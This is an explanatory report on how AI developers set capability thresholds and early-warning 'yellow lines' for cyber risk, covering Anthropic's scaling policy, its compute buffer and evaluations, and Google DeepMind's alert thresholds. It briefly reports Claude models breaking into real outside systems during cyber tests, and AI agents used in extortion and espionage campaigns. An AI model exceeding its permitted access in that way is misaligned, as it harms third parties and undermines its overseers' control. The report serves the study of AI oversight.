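# Setting yellow lines below red lines for AI cyber capabilities

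## What red lines and yellow lines are, and why there must be a gap

In AI safety policy, a red line is a level of ability that a developer or regulator judges too dangerous for a model to have unless specified safeguards are in place. A yellow line is a lower level that testers can measure. Crossing it triggers preparation, closer testing or early safeguards while the red line is still some way off. The gap between the two lines is the safety margin. For hacking, the red line might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and the yellow line might be a score on practice exercises that models reach earlier.

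Red lines and yellow lines are both part of what Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls an if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. Mitigations are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filters against misuse, restricted access, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting their own thresholds.

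### How developers word a cyber red line

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, sets out the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor", enabling them to find new, high-value vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker can use) and automate exploiting them. Such an actor has roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive hacking. Uplift is the extra ability an attacker gains from the model, compared with the tools already available.

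A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can run a whole attack against "reasonably hardened targets", or if it can find and exploit operationally useful vulnerabilities without human labour. Meta describes an outcome, the "automated end-to-end compromise" of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor login switched on. Nearly all the companies also treat the discovery of zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, as a major step up. These wordings go out of date quickly. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and April, after the Forum had made its list.

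These red lines are defined in words rather than numbers. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to exercise their own judgment, and those developers have a financial interest in the answer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts, who rated their agreement from −2 to +2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, while leaving AI companies alone to set them scored −1.43. A yellow line has to be measurable, so whoever draws one must first decide what test result corresponds to the red line's wording, and this accounts for a good part of the difficulty of setting a margin.

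"Uplift" is also relative, and developers disagree about the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at that time measured a model's risk before mitigations against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared it with whatever tools were currently available. Under a moving baseline, a rival's release of a similar model raises the red line. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up although none crosses a line. A yellow line set at a fixed test score doesn't move when the red line rises, so the margin between them can widen without anyone deciding that it should.

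Outside the companies, "red line" often means something stricter. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, holds that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures called on governments to set red lines, by which they meant internationally agreed bans that hold under any circumstances (CGTN, 2025). For their survey, Schuett and colleagues likewise defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", and noted that no definition is universally accepted. The definition affects how much margin is needed. A warning ahead of a ban has to leave time to stop, but the company frameworks contain conditional lines, and a warning ahead of one of those has to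 leave time to build safeguards, which can take much longer.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Amazon's and OpenAI's wordings are capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. A risk threshold specifies an amount of harm and its highest acceptable likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a cyber example in which the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries specify the numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

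For hacking, X and Y are very hard to estimate. The harm depends on how many criminals want to use the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. They say a company should first decide how much harm is tolerable, then map how a capability could lead to harm, and then look for the level of capability at which the harm would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company bases everyday decisions mainly on this threshold because testers can at least try to check whether a model has reached it. They also say companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe without asking how likely one is, which can make a threshold too strict.

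Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many cyber thresholds rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence from real attacks. They want thresholds expressed as numbers, with uncertainty included, "so that we know when we are approaching them", which is roughly the purpose of a yellow line.

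A developer can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold. In most frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, the developer must first show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy the model or continue training it. Developers need time to build and test those safeguards, so the yellow line has to be far enough below the red line to give them that time.

### Three kinds of test

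Developers can't test a red-line capability by letting a model attack a real power grid, so they use substitute tests. The most common is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a vulnerable system inside an isolated environment. They give the model a command line and some standard hacking tools, and record whether it retrieves the flag. The scoring is unambiguous, and testers can make the exercises steadily harder. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that testers tell the model explicitly what to look for, which a real attacker would not know, and that the model may have seen published solutions during training. Developers also equip their models differently, so one company's score is hard to compare with another's.

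A cyber range is a more elaborate test that simulates a whole network. The model has to find a way in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and reach an objective, much as in a real intrusion, though usually nobody is defending the network.

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people with security tasks. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. Of the three, an uplift study comes closest to Amazon's wording, while a cyber range comes closer to Meta's. Uplift studies are awkward to repeat for every new model because they need human volunteers.

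All three are proxy tests, safe tasks that stand in for a dangerous one. Karnofsky's "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, are also proxies. For cyber operations, he imagines giving a model to hackers typical of a moderately resourced state programme and having them attempt difficult attacks on consenting organisations. If they succeeded, developers would have no practical way left to check whether the model raises real-world risk, though the success would not prove that it does. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

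Proxy tests can overstate a model's capabilities if it has memorised the solutions or faces no defenders, and understate them if it has poor tools or too little computing power. The Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence together, but admits that the field does not yet know which combination is enough.

### What people mean by a yellow line

The phrase has at least three meanings, and a comfortable margin in one sense guarantees nothing in another.

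A yellow line can be an easier version of the task that represents the red line, simplified so that any model that fails it would also fail the full task. Anthropic used the term this way in 2024. In the discussion under *Anthropic: Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a member of staff gave the example of a test of autonomous replication that skips one awkward step, registering a misspelt web domain. A model that passes the easier test may be just short of the red line or nowhere near it.

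A yellow line can also mark an earlier point on the path of improvement. The gap is then measured in training computation, months, or the length of task a model can handle, and the claim is that, at the present pace, future models have at least this much growth left before they reach the red line. Anthropic's sixfold buffer in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) was one such gap. Suppose an easy test leaves out a single step, and the next model, four months later, has mastered that step. The test was logically sound, but it gave only four months' notice, which is too little if the safeguards take eight.

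It can also mean a zone with its own safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe this pattern in other industries. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must usually reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Microsoft's AI framework has a similar structure, with low, medium, high and critical levels.

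*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, plots a system's capability against its safety and argues that the two should ideally rise at the same rate, along a line at 45 degrees. Red lines lie to the lower right of the plot, where capability has far outrun safety and the consequences could be irreversible. The yellow line is both an early warning that a system is nearing that region and the start of a zone where the developer owes more rigorous assurance and stricter safety protocols. Below it, a model needs only basic testing and evaluation. The paper gives no figure for where the yellow line should lie and calls for a scientific consensus on it. Because the plot includes safety, the same hacking skill could be yellow at a laboratory with strong safeguards and red at one without them, whereas a line based on a test score alone would treat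 both laboratories the same.

### Why the two lines cannot sit together

Suppose a town floods when the river reaches five metres at the houses. The water is rising ten centimetres an hour. Someone reads the gauge every three hours, and the flood barriers take five hours to put up, so in the worst case the river could rise for eight hours, or 80 centimetres, between the last reading that seemed safe and the barriers being ready. The gauge can be off by 20 centimetres either way. It also sits in a sheltered bend, where the water is always about 30 centimetres lower than at the houses. To be safe, the town should call out the crews when the gauge shows 3.70 metres, not five. This figure is cautious, because the worst timing and the largest error will seldom occur together.

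A cyber yellow line must sit some distance below the red line for the same three reasons. The 80 centimetres correspond to lead time, which is the wait until the next test plus the time it takes to put safeguards in place. Karnofsky identifies two safeguards that are slow. Getting models to reliably refuse harmful requests is an open problem that nobody can promise to solve by a given date, and strong protection of model weights could take a lot of advance planning.

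The gauge's wobble corresponds to the error bar, the range of true values compatible with a test result. A model that solves 12 of 20 exercises might well solve 10 or 14 of another 20 just as hard. The sheltered bend corresponds to the elicitation shortfall. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, and the shortfall is the ability that the testers missed but a determined user could bring out. Random error can make a model look more or less capable than it is, but the shortfall only makes it look less capable, and repeating the same test does not reduce it.

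The pace of AI progress is harder to judge than the rise of a river, which the town can watch. A surveyor would also only need to measure the effect of the bend once, whereas each new prompting trick or tool can change the shortfall for a model that is already on the market.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a model crosses the yellow line while still far below the red one. A miss occurs when a model reaches the red line with no warning, or so soon after the warning that the safeguards are not ready. Lowering the yellow line makes misses rarer and false alarms more frequent. One respondent quoted by Schuett and colleagues described the same trade-off for training compute thresholds, saying that a threshold set too low subjects too many models to scrutiny and one set too high becomes "a decorative measure".

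A miss could be very costly. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two exploits, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Karnofsky thinks it plausible that yearly losses would reach tens of billions if exploits like those became far more common and defenders could not keep up. He also says that the case for extreme damage is probably weaker for cyber than for some other dangers, and that losses from major attacks seemed to be falling in late 2024, when he was writing.

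Jackson and colleagues recount two less reassuring cases from the following year, both investigated by Anthropic. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Some misses also cannot be undone, because a developer cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or that it has published.

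A single false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, but the harm is still significant. If crossing the line means a pause, the company has to move people around and interrupt other projects, as the Anthropic staff member in the *Anthropic: Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy* discussion put it. In cyber, a false alarm also harms people outside the company. Programmers need the same skill to find and fix flaws that attackers need to exploit them, and AI developers already use their models to search widely used open-source software for unknown vulnerabilities. A needless restriction slows that work. It may most affect small organisations, which, the Frontier Model Forum notes, may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements. Filters can also block legitimate work, since an attacker's question about an exploit can look just like a security tester's.

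A developer also cannot drop the line by assuming that defence will win. Karnofsky thinks a model with top-tier hacking skills might be at least as useful to defenders as to attackers, but says this is not assured, "especially in the short run", when new exploits could arrive faster than anyone can patch them. He suggests intensively studying how such a model could help both attackers and defenders before releasing it widely.

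How low a developer can set the yellow line depends largely on what crossing it triggers. If the developer must halt training and withdraw the model, a false alarm would be very expensive. A false alarm would cost far less if it led only to further tests, starting work on the filters early and releasing the model to vetted defenders first, so the developer could set the line lower.

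## Anthropic's yellow-line tests and its compute buffer

Anthropic put a number on its safety margin in 2023 and withdrew it thirteen months later. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), in force from 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and placed the company's then-current models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The start of level 3 was in effect the red line. Anthropic promised to protect the weights to a level-3 standard before training such a model, and to have level-3 safeguards against misuse before deploying it.

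Anthropic had not yet worked out where level 3 began for hacking. It was starting with biological weapons and planned to define the cyber threats, capabilities and tests later, with outside experts. The buffer was a general rule, so it would apply to any cyber line.

### Six times effective compute, in months

Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation used in training and improvements in training methods. If a better method halves the computation needed to train a model, the same amount of computation provides twice as much effective compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as cross-entropy loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

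Testers were to examine a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger slightly below the level of capability it was worried about, and aimed for a gap of six times effective compute. The gap had to be larger than the fourfold testing interval because a model might fall just short of the trigger at one test, then train on to four times the effective compute before the next. With a sixfold gap, the model would still be below that level, and training could continue for a while during testing.

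If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a sixfold gap lasts 12 × ln 6 ÷ ln g months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow sixfold | Time to grow fourfold | Time left if the model crosses the trigger just after a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.3 months | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 30 times | 6.3 months | 4.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 100 times | 4.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.1 months |

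The top row is close to an example in a footnote to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in which computation triples in a year and algorithms become three times better, for ninefold growth in all. At that pace, the buffer would last just under ten months. At twice that pace, or 81-fold growth in a year, it would last just under five.

The last column is the most useful for planning because nobody can count on a test falling on the right day. The three-month rule raises the worst case to about six months at tenfold growth and to under two months at hundredfold growth, provided the rule also applied during training, which the wording left open. All these figures assume smooth growth, but companies train large models one after another, so effective compute rises in jumps. A single large run could use up the whole buffer much faster than the yearly average suggests.

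Even the longest buffer in the table, nine months, is less than half the time Anthropic took to put its level-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic was already preparing them in September 2023 and activated them twenty months later, in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It did not need them sooner, so twenty months is not the fastest possible time.

The 2023 policy dealt with this by pausing training. If a model triggered a test before the protection for its weights was ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the model. If the model was close to level 3, training would stay stopped until the protection was in place. If it had already passed level 3, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. So the buffer only had to be wide enough for Anthropic to stop in time. This design is coherent, but it makes every crossing disruptive, and the buffer works only if the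 company is willing to stop.

The buffer also had to cover growth between tests, the weeks the tests themselves took, and any shortfall in elicitation. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw a released model if someone later got more capability out of it. Once a full fourfold interval has passed, only a factor of 1.5 is left for everything else.

### What the yellow-line tests were meant to prove

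In May 2024, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reframed the policy by introducing "Red Line Capabilities", abilities that would make a model too risky to store or deploy under the safeguards of the time. The company would either show that a model lacked them or act as if it had them.

In an online discussion of the post, an Anthropic employee explained that the yellow-line tests were simplified to make them easier to run. A model that failed them would also have failed the red-line tests, so it was cleared, but passing them proved very little. If a model passed, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had stronger safeguards or had designed and run new tests showing that the model was below the red line.

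The second option is reasonable if the original test was too easy. But it also lets the company respond to a crossed yellow line by setting a higher one. The employee described this as the ideal course, with the tests staying ahead of the models until the safeguards were ready. Whether this is prudent or just relaxes the standard depends on how good the new test is, which outsiders usually can't judge.

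Failing a test is a good reason to clear a model only if it failed because it lacked the ability. If it failed because the testers prompted it poorly, a patient attacker might still get it to complete the full task. Anthropic conceded that it could not guarantee eliciting every relevant capability. It also pointed to a problem with no clean solution, which is that trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous skill gradually becomes training the model to have it.

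It was never quite clear where the sixfold gap sat. The employee placed the yellow-line tests below the red line, and the red line six times below real danger. Other readers put the sixfold gap between the yellow and red lines. No one explained how a ratio of compute became a test score. For autonomous replication, the one area with worked-out tests, Anthropic set five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as exploiting a database flaw in a mock version of Anthropic's own API to get free access, or writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and crossed the line if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called this 50% threshold "conservative" and said the threshold implemented the buffer, but gave no calculation linking half the tasks to a factor of six.

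### The cyber test of Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic ran the first full trial on Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. By then the company had a cyber threshold, at least for testing. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, a model had to meet two conditions to reach it. First, the model had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of six classes of expert-level exercise. In some exercises, it had to find and describe an advanced vulnerability in a body of code, and in others it had to write a working exploit. Second, expert security researchers had to read the successful transcripts and judge that they showed a professional researcher's intuition.

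The counting rule on its own is quite sensitive. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance of at least one success in five tries. If it were that weak in all six classes, and the tries were independent, it would still meet the two-class rule 78% of the time. A yellow line should be this sensitive so that it catches a skill while it is still unreliable. The experts' veto makes the test less sensitive, because a reviewer is likely to find an unreliable skill unimpressive.

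Anthropic judged that Claude 3 Opus had not crossed the yellow line, although it scored 30% on one of the vulnerability-finding tasks. According to the published account, the model succeeded in at most one class when the rule required two, and the transcripts didn't worry the advisers. The model had needed substantial hints, and the exercise assumed that an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Without hints, it made no meaningful progress on any task and tended to cycle through generic exploits.

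With detailed hints, though, the model often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections to work, and Anthropic thought better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of its failures. Staff also informally estimated that with three more months of elicitation work and no further pretraining, the model would have a 5% chance of crossing a cyber yellow line, compared with 30% for autonomous replication and 30% for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

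A reader asked how high such a forecast would have to be before Anthropic treated the line as already crossed. The employee replied that no forecast should trigger a pause, because the yellow line was already cautious and staff might understate their forecasts if they knew a high number would halt the company. The worry about incentives is fair, but this approach meant that the elicitation shortfall, which the staff had just estimated, played no part in the decision.

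### Did Anthropic move its own line?

One critic accused Anthropic of reinterpreting its threshold without saying so. In the main text of its 2023 policy, Anthropic had defined level 3 for autonomous replication as success on half of the listed tasks. Its 2024 test report described the same 50% as a yellow line, which sounded like only a warning before level 3. The critic argued that such a change needed a formal amendment.

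An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology had changed, because staff had started using "yellow line" for the level-3 threshold expressed as test scores. Another reader reread the policy and found it ambiguous, because it described the five tasks as examples and placeholders for a wider range of similarly difficult tasks. On that reading Anthropic had not changed its policy, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

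The same reader raised another objection that is harder to dismiss. If the five tasks were about as hard as those that define the red line, passing half of them gave no earlier warning than the red line itself. A model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer out of five half the time, and so would miss the yellow line despite having reached the red one. The lenient one-in-ten rule may have restored some margin, but nobody published how much.

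Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024. In the update log on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) records that testers finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain, which the company does not name, were "not explicitly designed to establish" the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because its methods could not yet support a confident estimate. It judged the risk minimal, since capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale. The three-day delay hardly matters, but if Anthropic could not tell whether the sixfold gap existed, the figure was only a goal.

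Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic's testers brought out enough of the models' ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR, an independent testing group, had already got 0.51 from the older model. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. This is one example, which the critics call cherry-picked, and the tasks weren't hacking, but a gap that large could exceed most safety margins.

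Anthropic defended fixed lines by arguing that specifying intolerable test results in advance keeps production pressure from weakening the standard, even if the thresholds are "somewhat crude or arbitrary". But a crude line is likely to need revision, and a company that revises its own line will look as if it is giving in to that pressure, even when the revision is sound.

### Version 2 drops the number

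Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the size of the buffer confidently. It also dropped the rule that testers should assume an attacker could spend up to 1% of the training cost on improving a model, and instead asked them to match the effort they expected from real adversaries.

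Anthropic also dropped its fixed tests, on the grounds that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or trigger too early. Instead, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Nobody had been able to measure the sixfold gap, so dropping it probably reduced protection very little. But outsiders lost a figure they could hold the company to, and "sufficiently far" is much harder to check.

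Version 2 also contained a less demanding kind of yellow line. Anthropic had decided that the autonomy skills it first listed did not call for level-3 safeguards, so it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, the company would test it further and speed up work on safeguards, but nothing would stop automatically. The company soon took similar early action on chemical and biological weapons, the main concern of its level-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need those protections, but that the company prepared them because it expected a coming model might. They were ready when the company released Claude Opus 4.

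Version 2 set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic's red team, which tests its models for dangerous skills, had seen hacking ability rise sharply. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* calls 2024 a "zero to one" moment for cyber, but judges that models at the time did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security.

### Version 3 has no cyber line

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its announcement of version 3.0, it argued that thresholds fixed in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but testers could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle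 the question, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

That last point complicates any yellow line whose crossing triggers closer testing. If the closer test finishes after the next model arrives, its results apply to a model that is no longer at the frontier. The developer then has to either act on the warning alone or not act.

The company's other reasons were political. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards lagged behind capability. In version 3.4, in force from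 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to delay, for models able to automate AI research, if it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all of them have contained their own risks. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The threshold table covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no row for cyber, and the announcement of version 3.0 does not explain why. Anthropic has kept testing cyber capabilities. It reported five cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 5, alongside cyber-range tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but no score on these tests triggers anything under the policy.

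### Mythos, Fable and the November delay

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model so far. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter of the model's system card, reports that the model had nearly exhausted the existing benchmarks. With minimal human steering, it could find zero-days in both open- and closed-source software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic gave vetted partners access through Project Glasswing rather than putting the model on general sale, and used automated classifiers to watch for misuse.

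AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that the model was a step up from earlier ones. OODA Loop reported that it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, and that no model could finish one before April 2025.

Anthropic later split its strongest model into two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described in its November 2026 release announcement as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This arrangement makes a false alarm less harmful, since vetted defenders still get the full model. It also depends heavily on the filters, because anyone who gets past Fable's has something close to Mythos. After bringing the earlier Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July, Anthropic proposed a common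 scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for rating how serious such a bypass is.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced further precautions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted these measures.

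Six weeks is a small margin by the standard of the 2023 policy, which had a target of a factor of six in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.3 in six weeks, and at hundredfold yearly growth the factor is 1.7. These figures overstate the margin, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. In their December 2026 reaction to Amodei's post, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

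### Before or after the danger point?

Anthropic had published no red line for cyber, so the timing of its restriction on Mythos Preview has to be judged against other companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold includes finding and exploiting operationally useful vulnerabilities without human labour. Mythos Preview was at that level or very near it when it was announced, so by OpenAI's standard the restriction came at the red line or after it. The evidence does not show whether the model had reached Meta's threshold, which is the automated compromise of a well-maintained corporate network. AISI's tests on simulated networks carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

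It also matters whether the danger is misuse or theft. Ordinary customers never had access to Mythos Preview, so the safeguard against misuse was in place before general release. But the weights became worth stealing once the model could hack, which was before any announcement, and vetting customers doesn't prevent theft. For this reason, the 2023 policy called for testing during training and for protecting the weights before training continued.

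The November measures look late for the models already in use. By then, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests, as Anthropic disclosed between July and September, and Fable 5.2 had been on general release for three weeks. Anthropic's decision to hold back new models until the filters improve also suggests that it was not satisfied with the filters it had. The measures are early for the next model because its pretraining has not begun, so the company can still finish the safeguards before training produces weights that could be stolen.

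## Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber attacks

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases the margin between its yellow and red lines on its testing schedule. It aims to set the yellow line low enough that no model can get from there to the red line before the next test. Anthropic instead tried to express its margin as a ratio of training compute, but could not measure it. DeepMind's rule is part of the Frontier Safety Framework, which the company first published in May 2024 and has revised three times. The latest version, 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

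The red line in this framework is the "critical capability level", the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm without safeguards. The yellow line is the "alert threshold", which Google checks for using "early warning evaluations" and can also judge by expert opinion. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying safeguards.

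### A margin as wide as the gap between tests

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the clearest account of the reasoning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. That assumption is only sound if capability grows without big jumps, so Google also tests whenever it sees an exceptional one.

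Suppose that, on some scale of hacking ability, the critical level is C and the alert threshold is A. Models improve by at most g per month, and T months pass between tests. If today's model is just below A, its successor can be no higher than A + g × T at the next test. Google's assumption therefore holds as long as

C − A ≥ g × T.

With the margin at this minimum, a model that reaches A exactly on test day gives Google T months of notice. But if the last model fell just short, its successor may already be at the critical level when the alarm first sounds. To leave B months for building safeguards as well, the margin would have to satisfy

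C − A ≥ g × (T + B).

If tests run every three months and safeguards take eight months to put in place, the alert threshold would have to allow for eleven months of progress instead of three. In the flood example, Google's rule allows for the three hours between gauge readings but not the five hours it takes to put up the barriers.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or add more precise tests. A pause protects against misuse by customers, because Google normally assesses a new frontier model before anyone outside the company has access to it, but it protects less against theft of the weights.

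For theft, though, B may be short. At the critical cyber level, Google recommends security slightly above the second of five levels defined by the RAND think tank, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. It says its own security may commonly exceed such baselines. Google argues that automated defence and social adaptation make more expensive protection unnecessary, but concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model. If Google is right that the extra protection is unnecessary, the missing months matter mainly for misuse filters.

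It is unclear how wide the margin is. Google described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels in May 2025, but as "marginally earlier" in version 3.1. This may only be a change in wording, and a narrow margin is consistent with the formula if tests are frequent. But neither document gives a score for the cyber alert, and version 3.1 doesn't set a fixed number of months between tests. In practice the interval follows the release schedule, and successive Gemini models have been released from four weeks to more than three months apart.

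Google may also lower the alert threshold, or test more often, if progress speeds up and the buffer looks too thin. It can also update the threshold after a model crosses it, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. As with Anthropic's option of designing a new test, outsiders can't check such a change, in this case because they don't know the original threshold.

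### The red line as the cost of an attack

In May 2025, Google had two critical levels for cyber. A model would reach the "uplift" level if it cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI tools. It would reach the "autonomy" level if it drastically reduced the cost of complete attacks on organisations with weak security, for example by automating them.

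To connect such costs to test scores, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Specialists then estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

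A tenfold saving requires removing 90% of an attack's total cost, so a model that removed 80% would cut the cost only fivefold. The expensive phases that the model can't do limit the saving, which is a good reason to test the skills those phases require and not just count how many exercises a model can solve.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 of the framework in September, and by November the cyber red line had changed. Google had removed the autonomy level, and the uplift level now required enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In version 3.1, Google measures that harm against a world without generative AI. This baseline is stricter because all the help that AI gives now counts. But Google also removed the factor of ten and did not define "severe" with a number, so nobody outside the company can say whether the red line is now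 higher or lower.

### The first alarm

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in spring 2025. Google had tested the March version on two suites of capture-the-flag exercises. The older suite combined a public collection of easy exercises, medium ones that Google wrote, and hard ones from the training site Hack the Box. The model solved 75 of 76 easy exercises, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

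The newer "key skills" benchmark drew on 50 challenges from an outside vendor. It covered reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an attack. Google designed the easy challenges for the level of a college student, the medium ones for a graduate student, and the hard ones for an experienced professional. The March model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones, and 4 of 12 hard ones.

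Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for uplift but had reached neither critical level, because it still failed most of the hard challenges, which Google called representative of real-world scenarios. Google thought a revision of the model "in the next few months" could reach the red line. It planned to respond by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

The alert affected Google's testing six weeks later, when it updated the model in May. Google did not repeat its tests for biological weapons, AI research or deception, because the March version had stayed below those alert thresholds. That version had reached the cyber threshold, so Google reran the key-skills benchmark and got nearly the same result, with 5 of 8 easy, 13 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard. The thresholds are designed to work this way, letting Google skip retesting an updated model only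 if the earlier version stayed below them.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, also reached the cyber alert threshold (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025).

### Gemini 3 Pro runs out of test

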